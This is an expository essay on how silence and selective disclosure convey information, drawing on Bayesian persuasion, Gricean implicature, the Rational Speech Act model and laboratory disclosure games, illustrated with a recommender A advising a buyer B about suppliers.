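Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the theory with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100.

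The prosecutor can do better by choosing a less accurate investigation, as long as he must report whatever it finds. His best choice incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty and 30 innocent. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she puts the chance of guilt at 50% for each of these 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She knows the remaining 40 are innocent. Her estimates still average to 30%, yet she convicts twice as many people as she would if she knew the truth.

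This works only because the prosecutor can't change or hide the result. If he could say whatever he liked, his claims would be cheap talk. As Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) note in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, he then couldn't credibly tell the judge anything useful. Commitment therefore makes an untrustworthy sender more informative, but it makes a sender with verifiable good news less informative, because it lets A leave sound suppliers unpraised when it would otherwise have praised them all.

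The prosecutor hides his weak cases among strong ones by sending the same favourable message for both, "the evidence incriminates this defendant". If A could do the same, it could persuade a more cautious B that accepts at most a 10% risk and so buys from nobody without further information. A would commit to recommending all 80 sound suppliers and 8 of the bad ones. A recommended supplier would then carry a 9% risk, and B would buy from all 88.

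If A may recommend only sound suppliers, it can sell at most 80 to this cautious B. Bad suppliers can then hide only among sound ones that A hasn't recommended, which helps them only if B is willing to buy from a supplier it has heard nothing about.

### Keeping silence below B's threshold

Silence raises B's estimate of the risk at any speaking rate above zero, but a small rise may not change what B does. Let t be B's threshold, the highest risk at which it still buys. Silence leaves B's conduct alone as long as

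(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − s)) ≤ t

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)(1 − t) ≤ tp(1 − s), and solving for s gives

s ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − t) / (pt)

With p = 0.8 and t = 0.3, the highest safe speaking rate is about 0.42, so A may recommend at most 33 of the 80 sound suppliers and must leave the other 47 unpraised. To keep the risk among unpraised suppliers from exceeding t, there must be at least (1 − t)/t sound suppliers for every bad one in that group, or about 2.3 when t = 0.3.

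| B's threshold t | Highest safe speaking rate | Sound suppliers recommended | Sound suppliers left unpraised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 20 | 60 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 33 | 47 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 60 | 20 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 75 | 5 |

If the threshold is below 20%, no speaking rate works, because B wouldn't buy from an unknown supplier even if A never spoke.

Keeping to the bound leaves most sound suppliers unpraised when B is at all cautious. If B buys from praised and unpraised suppliers alike, A's praise doesn't affect whom B buys from. It is useful only if B does something else with it, such as placing larger orders with praised suppliers. The designer must then decide which of B's decisions silence may affect.

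The limit on A's speaking rate has to hold for everyone who observes A's silence. If a second buyer has a threshold of 25%, A may recommend only 20 suppliers. The limit also has to hold within every group of suppliers that B can tell apart. Suppose half the sound suppliers and half the bad ones are large firms, and the 33 recommendations go to 28 large firms and 5 small ones. The risk that an unpraised large firm is bad is then 45%, so B drops all 22 of them, even though the overall speaking rate is within the limit.

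Repeated silences count toward the same limit. If A decides afresh in each of ten rounds whether to recommend a sound supplier, it must keep its chance of doing so at about 5% per round for B's estimate to stay below 30% after ten silences. A designer can avoid this by having A decide once for each supplier and keep to that decision, so that later silences give B no new information.

### A platform that wants silence to change minds

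A designer may also want silence to move the receiver's belief past her threshold. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a platform that sometimes tells a forecaster that a colleague agrees with her but never that the colleague disagrees. The platform does this so that a forecaster who hears nothing will doubt her first opinion.

In the model, two forecasters predict which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Each knows whether her own ability is high or low. Each receives a private piece of evidence and files a first forecast, which she can't change. She then receives a second piece of evidence and files a final forecast. Between the first and final forecasts, the platform may show one of the two (the "forecaster") her peer's first forecast. It announces beforehand how often it will show agreements and how often disagreements. A client sees all four forecasts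 and the platform's message before making a decision, so the platform hides disagreements only while the forecaster is revising.

After the outcome is known, each forecaster earns a wage equal to the market's updated probability that she has high ability. This can tempt a low-ability forecaster to ignore new evidence. In Lukyanov's main numerical example, 40% of forecasters have high ability. Their first piece of evidence is right 82.5% of the time and their second 95%. For low-ability forecasters the figures are 55% and 62.5%, so both types should trust the second piece more. When the two pieces conflict, the odds that a low-ability forecaster's first forecast was right are 11 to 15, or 0.73. But if the market expected everyone to follow the second piece, sticking to a correct first forecast would improve her reputation about twice as much as correcting a wrong one. She would therefore revise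 only if those odds were about 0.51 or lower. With no feedback, low-ability forecasters stick to their first forecast in 22% of such conflicts, and the client never learns what the new evidence was.

An agreement from the peer makes this worse. In the example, a low-ability forecaster who has seen one sticks to her first forecast in 54% of conflicts. Silence has the opposite effect. Let a be the chance that the peer's first forecast is right, and s the share of agreements that the platform shows. If the forecaster's own first forecast is right, the peer agrees with probability a, so she hears nothing with probability 1 − as. If it is wrong, the peer agrees with probability 1 − a, and she hears nothing with probability 1 − (1 − a)s. Silence therefore multiplies the odds that she was right by

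(1 − as) / (1 − (1 − a)s)

For a = 0.7, this is 1 when the platform never shows anything, 0.76 when it shows half the agreements, and 0.43 when it shows them all.

In the main example, a is 0.66 and silence has to lower the odds from 0.73 to 0.51, a factor of 0.70. The platform does this by showing about 71% of agreements. Low-ability forecasters who hear nothing then always follow their new evidence when it conflicts with the old. Showing more agreements would bring no further benefit after silence, and would give more forecasters the confirmation that makes them stubborn. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions on ability and accuracy, this is the best of all rules that set one rate for showing agreements and another for showing disagreements. The platform aims for exactly the rate at which silence changes conduct, whereas the designer in the supplier example wanted to stay below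 it.

With a single peer, if the platform showed every agreement, silence would always mean disagreement, just as it always meant a bad supplier under the must-praise rule. To keep silence ambiguous, the platform has to withhold some agreements at random.

With two peers, it can avoid the lottery by sending a confirmation only when both agree with the forecaster. Silence then means either that the peers disagree with each other or that both disagree with her. When a = 0.7, silence multiplies the odds that she was right by 0.56. The benefit comes when the peers are split. If she saw both their forecasts, they would cancel out and she would be as stubborn as before. Because she hears nothing, she has to allow for the possibility that both peers disagree with her, so she follows her new evidence.

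The gains from selective disclosure are small. In the one-peer example, the client decides correctly in 77.8% of cases if the platform shows nothing, 78.9% if it shows everything and 79.2% under the best selective rule. The selective rule therefore produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure and 14 more than full secrecy. For the two-peer rule, Lukyanov proves gains of at least 1.9 per thousand over full disclosure and 1.6 over full secrecy when abilities are similar.

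Full secrecy beats the selective rule when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If missing an event is nine times as bad for the client as a false alarm, the client acts as if the event will happen unless both forecasters say twice that it won't. A stubborn forecaster can help produce a false all-clear. When the first forecasts agree but a low-ability forecaster's new evidence contradicts her own forecast, she sticks to it 38% of the time under the selective rule, because she has often seen the agreement, and only 22% of the time under secrecy. Secrecy is also better if forecasters care only about being right, because they then revise without needing silence to prompt them, and showing agreements only makes some of them keep their first forecast.

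These comparisons assume that forecasters give informative opinions. The model has another equilibrium in which they report at random and the market ignores them, and no feedback rule can improve on that. The calculations also treat the forecasters' evidence as independent. If they all used the same faulty data, they would often agree for the wrong reason, and an unconfirmed forecast would mean something different.

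Lukyanov also shows that the platform could reveal some disagreements without changing what silence means. If it opened a random half of all files and applied the selective rule to the rest, silence would be half as common but would shift the forecaster's odds by the same factor. That factor depends only on the ratio of the share of agreements withheld to the share of disagreements withheld. The gain over full disclosure would halve.

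### An auditor who chooses her silences

Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, describes an auditor who uses silence in a similar way without committing to a rule. She knows the proper value of an asset that is hard to price. The firm's manager doesn't, and wants the highest figure she will accept. He proposes a figure. Her loss is the square of the gap between his figure and the proper value if she accepts, and 1 if she rejects, so she accepts any figure within 1 of the proper value.

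If she tells him the value is 5, he proposes 6, and she is no better off than if she had rejected it. If she says nothing and he thinks any value from 1 to 9 is equally likely, he proposes 8. She rejects that proposal three times in four, and her average loss is 0.83.

Matsuno calls the values she keeps to herself the silence set. By revealing only high values, she turns silence into a sign that the value is lower, so the manager asks for less. When all values are equally likely, this gains her nothing. If she reveals only values above 7, the manager proposes 6 when she is silent. She then gets an acceptable proposal when the value is between 5 and 7 instead of between 7 and 9, and the two ranges are equally likely.

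When values follow a bell curve, the auditor can gain by moving the manager's proposal towards the middle, where most values lie. In Matsuno's example, the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If she never speaks, the manager proposes 1.78 and her average loss is 0.62. She does best by staying silent whenever the value is below 2.61, so she speaks in only about 5% of cases. The manager then responds to silence by proposing 1.61, and her average loss falls to 0.59. High values are good news for the manager, so the auditor has chosen a positive-only rule. He can infer from her silence that the value is below 2.61, and she relies on that leak to restrain him.

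Because she has made no commitment, she must be willing to follow this plan in every case. When she is supposed to reveal a value, staying silent must not get her a better proposal. Here the cutoff of 2.61 is exactly 1 above the proposal that follows silence, so at the cutoff she does equally well whether she reveals the value or stays silent. Many other silence sets would fail this test.

Vague statements work far better for her than silence. In the example with values from 1 to 9, she could divide that interval into five equal ranges and tell the manager which one applies. He would always propose something acceptable, and her average loss would fall from 0.83 to 0.25. A ban on unfavourable messages would stop her from naming the lower ranges, which keep him from asking for too much.

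A well-meaning sender may also withhold bad news without having committed to a rule in advance. Lukyanov, Shamruk and colleagues (2022), in *Public Communication with Externalities*, consider a sender who cares about a whole group, such as a bank's depositors, when each member ignores how her choice affects the others. The sender can withhold what it knows but can't falsify it, and it conceals an interval of possible findings because of how the group would react. As in Dye's model, concealment works only because the sender sometimes has no information. If the sender is given a bias that partly offsets the effect of the members' choices on one another, the interval shrinks and the group is better off.

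### If the sender can break its rule unseen

Suppose again that A has promised to recommend only 33 sound suppliers. B places a large order with each recommended supplier, an ordinary order with any other whose risk is at most 30%, and no order above that. A knows of 47 other sound suppliers that would get larger orders if it recommended them. If B couldn't detect the breach, A would recommend them all, leaving only the 20 bad suppliers unrecommended. If B foresees this, it won't believe the promise and will treat silence as proof that a supplier is bad, just as it did when A had made no promise.

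Dai and colleagues call a belief "non-credible" if the sender could gain by selectively revealing more to a receiver who holds it. B's 30% estimate after silence is non-credible when praise brings larger orders. If B gave every supplier it accepted the same size order, A would gain nothing by breaking its promise to withhold praise, but its recommendations wouldn't affect B's orders either. So if A works for commission, B can trust it to withhold praise only when praise wouldn't increase the order.

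B may be able to enforce the promise by counting. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender who can depart from its announced rule as long as it sends each message as often as it said it would. If the frequencies change, the receiver can punish the sender by treating its messages as uninformative. In the supplier example, A can recommend one sound supplier in place of another without changing what silence means, but B would notice if A recommended all 80. Small breaches are harder to catch. If A chooses at random, 38 recommendations in a batch of 100 suppliers would not look unusual. But if A regularly made that many, the risk in a supplier A didn't recommend would be 32%, above B's limit. A designer should therefore set the speaking rate somewhat below the bound.

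In Lukyanov's model, the platform may be tempted to warn a forecaster when it sees a serious disagreement. If forecasters expect such warnings, silence will reassure them. Lukyanov suggests announcing the rule before assigning the question, preserving the original forecasts and letting the client check the platform's messages against them afterwards. Checking is easier with the two-peer rule, because the forecasts determine whether the platform should have sent a confirmation, so a single case can expose a breach. Under the one-peer rule, the platform might withhold an agreement because of the lottery or because it decided to break the rule. To tell which, the client would need many cases or a record of the draws.

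Another approach is to limit what A learns, so that it has less good news to withhold. If A inspects a random 42 of 100 suppliers, and B can't tell which, A can recommend every sound one it finds and silence will again imply a risk of about 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a related result for their prosecutor. He can reach the same outcomes even when he is free to conceal his findings, as long as he can prove them and the judge knows which investigation he chose, because the judge will draw the right conclusion if he conceals them.

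But A might carry out more inspections in secret. Dai and colleagues model a sender who commits to one public test and can then run further tests privately, reporting only the results it likes. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but may run others after a drug has been approved. If the receiver knows how many extra tests the sender could run, there is no problem, because the sender can run that many meaningless tests and publish them all to prove that it is hiding nothing. If the receiver is unsure enough of the number, and the sender's best rule would leave the receiver with a non-credible belief, the sender can't do as well as it could with full commitment.

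Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more favourable result for the sender. In their main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it if the chance that it is good is at least 75%. The seller can run an unknown number of tests in private and needs to show only one result. Suppose that after each test there is an even chance that the seller can run another. The seller chooses a test that every good product passes and that a bad product passes 20% of the time, runs it as often as possible, and shows a pass if it gets one. If the buyer knew that the seller had run only one test, a pass would imply an 83% chance that the product is good. Allowing for hidden attempts, the buyer puts the chance at 75% and adopts. The seller does as well as it would with full commitment, because the test is strict enough to make up for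 the buyer's suspicion.

The two papers differ partly over what a receiver may believe when the sender shows it something unexpected. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the receiver may assume the worst after an unexpected disclosure, even if the disclosure proves that the news is good. This keeps the sender to its plan, but it resembles the behavior of the buyer who ignores precise, verified information, which Milgrom thought unreasonable. Arieli and Stewart also consider a receiver who must accept what a disclosure proves. In that case, if the sender's payoff depends only on what the receiver does, their condition for success is the same as Dai and colleagues' credibility condition. If A could win a larger order by proving a supplier sound, it would fail this condition.

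People who can commit don't always use commitment as the theory predicts. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested senders in the laboratory with and without commitment. In theory, commitment should reduce the information that senders pass on when their messages are verifiable and increase it when they aren't. Participants' behaviour changed in those directions, but some senders revealed too much when messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't, which Fréchette and colleagues call "commitment blindness". If A behaved like the senders who revealed too much, it would praise more sound suppliers than was in its own interest, and B would learn more about the bad ones from A's silence.

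## Linguistics: what listeners take an omission to mean

In the supplier example, B worked out what A's silence meant from how often A recommends sound suppliers. People reading a letter or hearing a remark rarely know such rates. Instead, they ask what a helpful and well-informed person would have said, and why the writer or speaker didn't say it.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), in which a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who wants a philosophy job. The teacher mentions only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he comes to tutorials regularly. Every word is favourable, yet the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy.

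Grice calls something conveyed in this way an implicature. His theory assumes that people in a conversation are cooperating, and he spells this out in maxims: say as much as the purpose requires, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant, be clear. The letter says much less than its purpose requires, and its reader can reason from there:

1. The employer needs to know about the pupil's philosophy, and the teacher is aware of this.
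2. The teacher could have written "he is a good philosopher" but did not.
3. Ignorance can't be the reason, because he taught the pupil.
4. Unwillingness to help can't be the reason either, because then he need not have written at all.
5. So he must have an opinion that he is reluctant to write down, and the only one that fits is that the pupil is bad at philosophy.

The reader's conclusion depends on what they had a right to expect the reference to include. The same two sentences would have been a decent reference if the pupil had applied to teach English.

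### "He doesn't think so" and "he thinks not"

The third step matters more than it seems to. The omission alone shows only that the teacher isn't prepared to say the pupil is good. To conclude that he thinks the pupil is bad, the reader must also assume that the teacher knows enough to have an opinion. Linguists call this the competence assumption.

Swanson's *Omissive Implicature* (2016) illustrates the two stages with the sentence "Prayer is permitted here". A listener who expects the speaker to be as informative as possible infers that she doesn't believe prayer is required, since she would have said so if she did. The listener can infer that she believes prayer is *not* required only if the speaker has all the relevant information. Swanson lists Uli Sauerland, and Robert van Rooij with Katrin Schulz, among the linguists whose theories make the stronger conclusion depend on the speaker's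 knowledge, or on what the listener believes about that knowledge.

Grice has an example in which the competence assumption fails. Someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". This answer also says less than the listener needs, but the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know which town.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested Grice's letter on 95 students at Cardiff University. Each student read a fictional application to study mathematics and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept the applicant, James. Some then read that James was punctual and tried to look smart. When this praise came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics for his last two years of school, the students' ratings fell. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, the ratings did not reliably change.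 The difference between teacher and tutor was only just significant, on a one-sided test.

A third group read the teacher's remark about punctuality after a paragraph praising James's mathematics, and their ratings rose. So the remark lowered ratings only when it drew attention to the missing praise for his mathematics.

Harris and colleagues explain the fall with Bayes' rule. Let n stand for a reference that doesn't mention mathematical ability. Faint praise should count against James if

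P(n | good at mathematics) < P(n | not good at mathematics)

The students also estimated these probabilities. Of the 62 who had read only the weak remark and gave usable estimates, 58 gave ones that satisfied the inequality. None of the other four lowered their rating. The inequality applies Stephens's condition for reasoning from missing evidence to a reference.

A speaker may also know only part of the answer. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) reports an experiment in which 50 people were told about Laura, whose company receives letters that almost always contain checks. Three letters have arrived. Laura says on the phone how many she has looked at, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Participants divided a $100 bet among the possible numbers of checks. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they bet more on two checks than on three, taking "some"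 to mean "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, this preference disappeared.

A second experiment replaced "some" with numbers. When Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a check, participants bet more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two, so they allowed for a check in the letter she hadn't opened. These results exclude the many participants who misjudged how much Laura knew. Even when she said she had looked at only two letters, people bet $35 on average that she knew the exact number.

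For A and B, this means that weak praise from A reveals more when B thinks A has inspected the supplier thoroughly. A could make its weak praise less damaging by saying how little it has checked, as long as it does so for both good and bad suppliers.

### Omissions that a ban explains

Grice usually treats implicature as something a speaker conveys by saying something, as the teacher did by writing a letter. Swanson extends the idea to people who say nothing. If listeners plainly expect someone to say S and she doesn't, she conveys that she lacked sufficient reason, all things considered, to say it. Swanson calls this an omissive implicature.

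Taken alone, this is a weak message, because her reason might be disbelief, tact, fear or a promise. Swanson gives the example of passengers on a subway car who say nothing while a man shouts racist abuse at a woman. They may agree with him, think he has a right to speak, or be afraid, and their silence doesn't show which. Listeners can infer more by ruling out some of the explanations.

An omission can support two opposite conclusions. Someone who says "Prayer is permitted here" has left out "prayer is required", but she has also left out "prayer is optional", which is just as short and informative. If the first omission shows that prayer isn't required, the second should show that it isn't optional and is therefore required. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. Swanson thinks listeners solve it case by case, using what they know about the situation. When a nurse tells a patient "You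 can come in now", the patient understands that he has to, because a direct order would have been rude.

A rule that allows only positive messages makes it easier to read weak praise as unfavourable. Suppose agent A calls a supplier "adequate", leaving out both "excellent" and "no better than adequate". If A can speak freely, the message is ambiguous because agent B has to explain both omissions. But if the rule bars A from saying "no better than adequate", B only has to explain why A didn't say "excellent".

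### When everyone knows about the ban

A known ban arguably cancels the implicature. Grice says a speaker can opt out of cooperating by making it plain that he won't say what the listener needs, for instance with "my lips are sealed". If the context makes it clear that he is opting out, the implicature is cancelled. A teacher whose school forbids criticism has a reason to leave things out that has nothing to do with this pupil. The fifth step of the reader's argument, from reluctance to a low opinion, then seems to fail, because the rule explains the reluctance.

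Swanson's discussion of coerced silence supports this. He argues that when pressure prevents someone from saying S, her silence conveys only that she lacked sufficient reason to say it. It would be wrong to infer that she disagrees with S, because the pressure already explains her silence. For the same reason, a coerced person's silence does not convey consent.

But the ban explains only why the teacher didn't write "he is a poor philosopher", so the absence of that sentence conveys nothing. The rule gives him no reason to leave out "he is a good philosopher", and the employer still wants to know whether he is. The first four of Grice's steps hold as before. The fifth needs a small change, because the reader no longer has to suppose that the teacher is hinting, only that he would have praised the pupil's philosophy if he had thought well of it.

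I take the reply to be right, with a restriction.

Readers can infer the teacher's low opinion from missing praise only if nothing else explains the omission. If he fears that an employer might sue over praise that turns out to be wrong, or if he never comments on any pupil's philosophy and says so, the omission has an innocent explanation. He has to opt out for good and bad pupils alike, because if he writes "my lips are sealed" only about weak pupils, readers will soon learn that the phrase means a pupil is weak.

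Swanson describes a speaker in a similar position. An interviewer asks a spokesman for the U.S. Steel Corporation whether convicts from Alabama's old forced-labour system are buried at a certain site. Saying yes would admit the company's liability. He answers "Possibly, quite possibly", and adds that he is unable to say that there are. His job explains why he doesn't say yes, but he was free to add that there might not be any, which would have suited his employer. In Swanson's reading, he omits this favourable point because he doesn't believe it, and so he conveys what he can't say outright. This is one philosopher's interpretation of one interview, and the word "quite" also contributes to the impression he gives.

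When A could warn B about a supplier, B could take A's silence as reassurance. B can't do that once B knows warnings are banned, but B can still reason that A would have recommended a good supplier.

### What A means and what B can infer

In Grice's account, the teacher *means* that his pupil is a poor philosopher only if he thinks the employer can work out this unstated message, and intends the employer to accept it or is at least willing to allow it. A teacher who hopes the employer will infer the message meets this condition. Another teacher might obey the ban in good faith and hope that nobody notices the gap. He means nothing by the omission, but an employer who knows how he writes references can draw the same conclusion from the same letter.

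The British Academy's *Paul Grice*, a memoir of the philosopher, illustrates the difference with someone who secretly leaves conclusive evidence where another person will find it. The other person comes to believe something, but the one who left the evidence hasn't meant it in Grice's sense. The tracks and fossils in the first section are evidence of this sort, since no one left them to tell anybody anything.

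Swanson, by contrast, holds that people can implicate things by accident, so he doesn't require an intention that the audience should recognise. He discusses the philosopher Charles Mills, who complained that Locke, Kant and others wrote at length about rights and persons but never produced a great work against conquest or slavery. Mills treats this silence as evidence that the subject didn't much interest them. Swanson thinks it is also an implicature, built up over a whole career, that the subject mattered less than the ones they chose. By his standard, a long run of missing recommendations could carry an implicature even if no single omission was surprising.

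This disagreement affects what B can hold A responsible for. If A only left something out, it can deny having meant anything, and it may be telling the truth. But the disagreement doesn't affect whether a leak has occurred, since a leak is a change in B's belief. Suppose A is a simple program that prints "recommended" whenever a supplier passes a test. It has no intentions, but B learns as much from a missing recommendation as it would if A were a person following the same rule. A designer who checks agents' messages only for deliberate hints will miss unintended leaks.

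### A model with three grades

The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's version has three layers. A literal listener takes each message at face value. A speaker prefers messages that would lead the literal listener towards the truth. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the message to the facts, knowing how the speaker chooses:

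L₀(state | message) ∝ P(state), if the message is true of that state, and 0 otherwise

S(message | state) ∝ L₀(state | message)^α

L₁(state | message) ∝ S(message | state) × P(state)

The number α measures how strictly the speaker picks the most informative message. It is 1 in what follows.

Suppose suppliers are excellent, adequate or poor, and each grade is equally common. A can say "excellent", "adequate" or "poor", or stay silent. "Adequate" is literally true of excellent suppliers too, and silence is compatible with any grade. If the supplier is excellent, the literal listener would give that grade a probability of 1 after "excellent", 1/2 after "adequate" and 1/3 after silence. A chooses among these options in proportion to those probabilities, so it says "excellent" 55% of the time, says "adequate" 27% and stays silent 18%. For an adequate supplier, A says "adequate" 60% of the time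 and is otherwise silent. For a poor one, it says "poor" 75% of the time and is otherwise silent.

The pragmatic B compares these rates. A is silent about 18% of excellent suppliers, 40% of adequate ones and 25% of poor ones, so when A is silent, the supplier is poor with probability 0.25 / (0.18 + 0.40 + 0.25), or 30%, slightly below the prior of 33%. If a ban removes "poor", A is silent about every poor supplier, and the probability rises to 63%.

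In this version, "adequate" keeps its meaning because A never says it about a poor supplier. That changes if B insists on an answer and A may stretch its words by one grade, calling adequate suppliers "excellent" and poor ones "adequate". The literal listener then takes "excellent" to cover the top two grades and "adequate" to cover all three. A calls suppliers in the top two grades "excellent" 60% of the time and "adequate" 40% of the time. It calls poor suppliers "poor" 75% of the time if that word is allowed, and always calls them "adequate" if it isn't.

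| What B hears | Is "poor" available? | Excellent | Adequate | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, strict words | Yes | 22% | 48% | 30% |
| Silence, strict words | No | 11% | 25% | 63% |
| "Adequate", stretched words | Yes | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| "Adequate", stretched words | No | 22% | 22% | 56% |

After the ban, a supplier that A calls "adequate" is more likely than not to be poor. A now uses "adequate" for poor suppliers, because the ban rules out a lower rating, and calls many adequate ones "excellent". If A still called all the adequate suppliers "adequate", the chance that a supplier with that rating is poor would be 44%. Readers of job references learn from experience to adjust for inflated praise in this way.

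The exact numbers depend on α and the literal meanings, which are assumptions. A stricter speaker makes the effect larger. With α at 4, the chance of "poor" after the ban rises to 85% for silence in the strict version and to 75% for "adequate" in the stretched version. B must also know which messages A could have sent. If B hasn't heard about the ban, it would still put the risk for a supplier described as "adequate" at 24%, when it is 56%.

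### Weak evidence from a speaker who wants to persuade

Speakers in this model want only to inform. Yoon and colleagues have built versions in which speakers also have social goals, and *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) adds a wish to persuade. Its speaker gives some weight, β, to making the listener believe a particular conclusion. The listener knows this and treats weak evidence for that conclusion as a sign that the speaker had no stronger evidence.

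In a test of this idea, 723 people completed a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less. Each contestant can see all five sticks and shows the judge one. Contestants can choose which stick to show but can't invent one, so their evidence is verifiable but selective.

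Participants first looked at a sample set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show. They then played the judge. A 6-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer" is literally evidence for "longer", because 6 is above the midpoint. But the 485 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest stick counted such weak evidence against the contestant. Their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 35, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average for the 238 who didn't expect the strongest stick stayed at 50.

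The contestant doesn't intend to convey that the sticks are short, so this is an inference from evidence and not an implicature in Grice's sense. The inference also doesn't require the two sides to cooperate. But Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations instead of assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. All the participants had also just thought about the contestants' choices, which may have prompted some of them to reason about what was missing.

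A third of participants took the stick more or less at face value, like the trusting B in the first section. A positive-only rule can keep bad news from a listener like B.

### When politeness works like a ban

Tact often stops people from criticising as harshly as they could. Listeners know this, so experiments on politeness show how people interpret mild words when they suspect the speaker is avoiding stronger ones.

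Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, asked 53 students in Toulouse to imagine that a club had discussed their poem or recipe. A member then told them either that "some people loved" it or that "some people hated" it. After "loved", 83% said it was not possible that everyone had loved it, but after "hated", only 58% ruled out that everyone had hated it. The remaining 42% allowed that the speaker might have softened the news.

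An alternative explanation is that "some hated it" is already bad enough that nobody cares whether everyone did. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this with 120 students in Durham by varying whose feelings were at stake. The students rated from 1 to 10 how likely a speaker would be to say that "some" people loved or hated something if she knew that all six did. When the listener had organised the trip or cooked the meal being discussed, the rating was 4.1 for "loved" and 5.6 for "hated". When the remark was about a stranger's trip or a restaurant's food, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.3, which were not reliably different. The contrast between the two situations was only borderline significant, but it fits the idea that listeners were allowing for tact.

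In a third experiment, 50 students judged speakers who said "some" when they knew "all" was true. The students rated this as inaccurate and rather dishonest whether the news was good or bad, but as kind when the news was bad. They therefore understood what the speakers had held back and why.

These results apply to a channel that allows mild criticism but not harsh criticism. Receivers who know about the restriction will treat a mild complaint as possibly severe, so the restriction partly fails and makes complaints that really are mild look worse. It still partly hides severe criticism, because more than half of the Toulouse students took "some" to mean "not all".

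*Believing What You're Told* (Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues, 2018) re-examines these findings by separating what listeners understand from what they believe. The students who thought everyone might have hated their poem may have understood the speaker to mean "not everyone" but not believed it. The distinction matters for a theory of language, but B's estimate of the bad news rises either way.

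Listeners also differ in how much candour they expect. In *Politeness and Honesty Contribute Additively to the Interpretation of Scalar Expressions* (Feeney and Bonnefon, 2012), 123 students in Belfast read short stories. In one, a publisher tells an author that she will receive lower royalties *or* lose an advance payment. The students were less inclined to infer "but not both" from bad news like this than when the publisher offered her two pleasant things. Students who rated themselves as more honest were more inclined to infer it, whether the news was good or bad. Both effects appeared again in a second group of 147. Feeney and Bonnefon suggest that honest people expect others to be as forthcoming as they are. A receiver who expects this would be slower to suspect that a sender had softened bad news, but quicker to conclude from weak praise that the sender had nothing better to say.

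## Laboratory experiments: how far people infer bad news from silence

The unraveling argument depends on receivers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Experimenters can check this in a laboratory because they know what each silent sender was hiding. Jin and colleagues did so with the five-number game described earlier, in which the receiver guesses the sender's number. In theory, the receiver should take silence to mean 1.

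### The five-number game with real players

In a laboratory at Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played the game for 45 rounds with anonymous partners who changed at random. The sender clicked "report" or "skip". The receiver saw either the number or a blank, and knew that a blank meant the sender had chosen to skip. A receiver earned 110 points for an exact guess and fewer for a worse one. A sender earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and lost 29 if the receiver guessed 1, whatever the number was.

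Some participants kept the same role throughout, and others might switch between sender and receiver from round to round. After every round, members of one group learned the true number, whether the sender had reported it, what the receiver had guessed and how much they had earned.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders revealing a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
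| Senders revealing a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders revealing a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders revealing a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders revealing a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers treated silence as bad news. Before hearing anything, their best guess was 3, and without feedback they lowered it to about 2.25 when the sender stayed silent. But the numbers senders withheld averaged about 1.75, so receivers made only about 60% of the correct adjustment.

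Senders took advantage of this. A sender with a 2 could expect a guess of about 2 after reporting it and 2.24 after staying silent, so more than half of the 2s stayed hidden. When Jin and colleagues later asked senders what they thought receivers had guessed after silence, the average answer in the fixed-role group was 2.27, almost exactly right. The receivers' trust therefore stopped the unraveling one step early, and a silent sender could often have a 2 rather than a 1.

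Receivers also estimated how often senders had revealed each number. In the fixed-role group, they thought senders had revealed 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, and they underestimated the rate for 3s too. In terms of the supplier example, they set the speaking rate too low and so thought silence was less informative than it was. Even people who had played both roles made the same mistake.

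Receivers differed widely, which the average guess does not show. Jin and colleagues modelled each receiver's belief as a mixture of the correct belief and a fully naive one, in which the receiver learns nothing from silence and still considers all five numbers equally likely. Most individuals were estimated to be close to one extreme or the other. The estimates for whole groups are imprecise because receivers could guess only in half steps, so a range of beliefs fits the same guess. The weight on the naive belief was between 4% and 59% in the fixed-role group, and between 0% and 14% with feedback.

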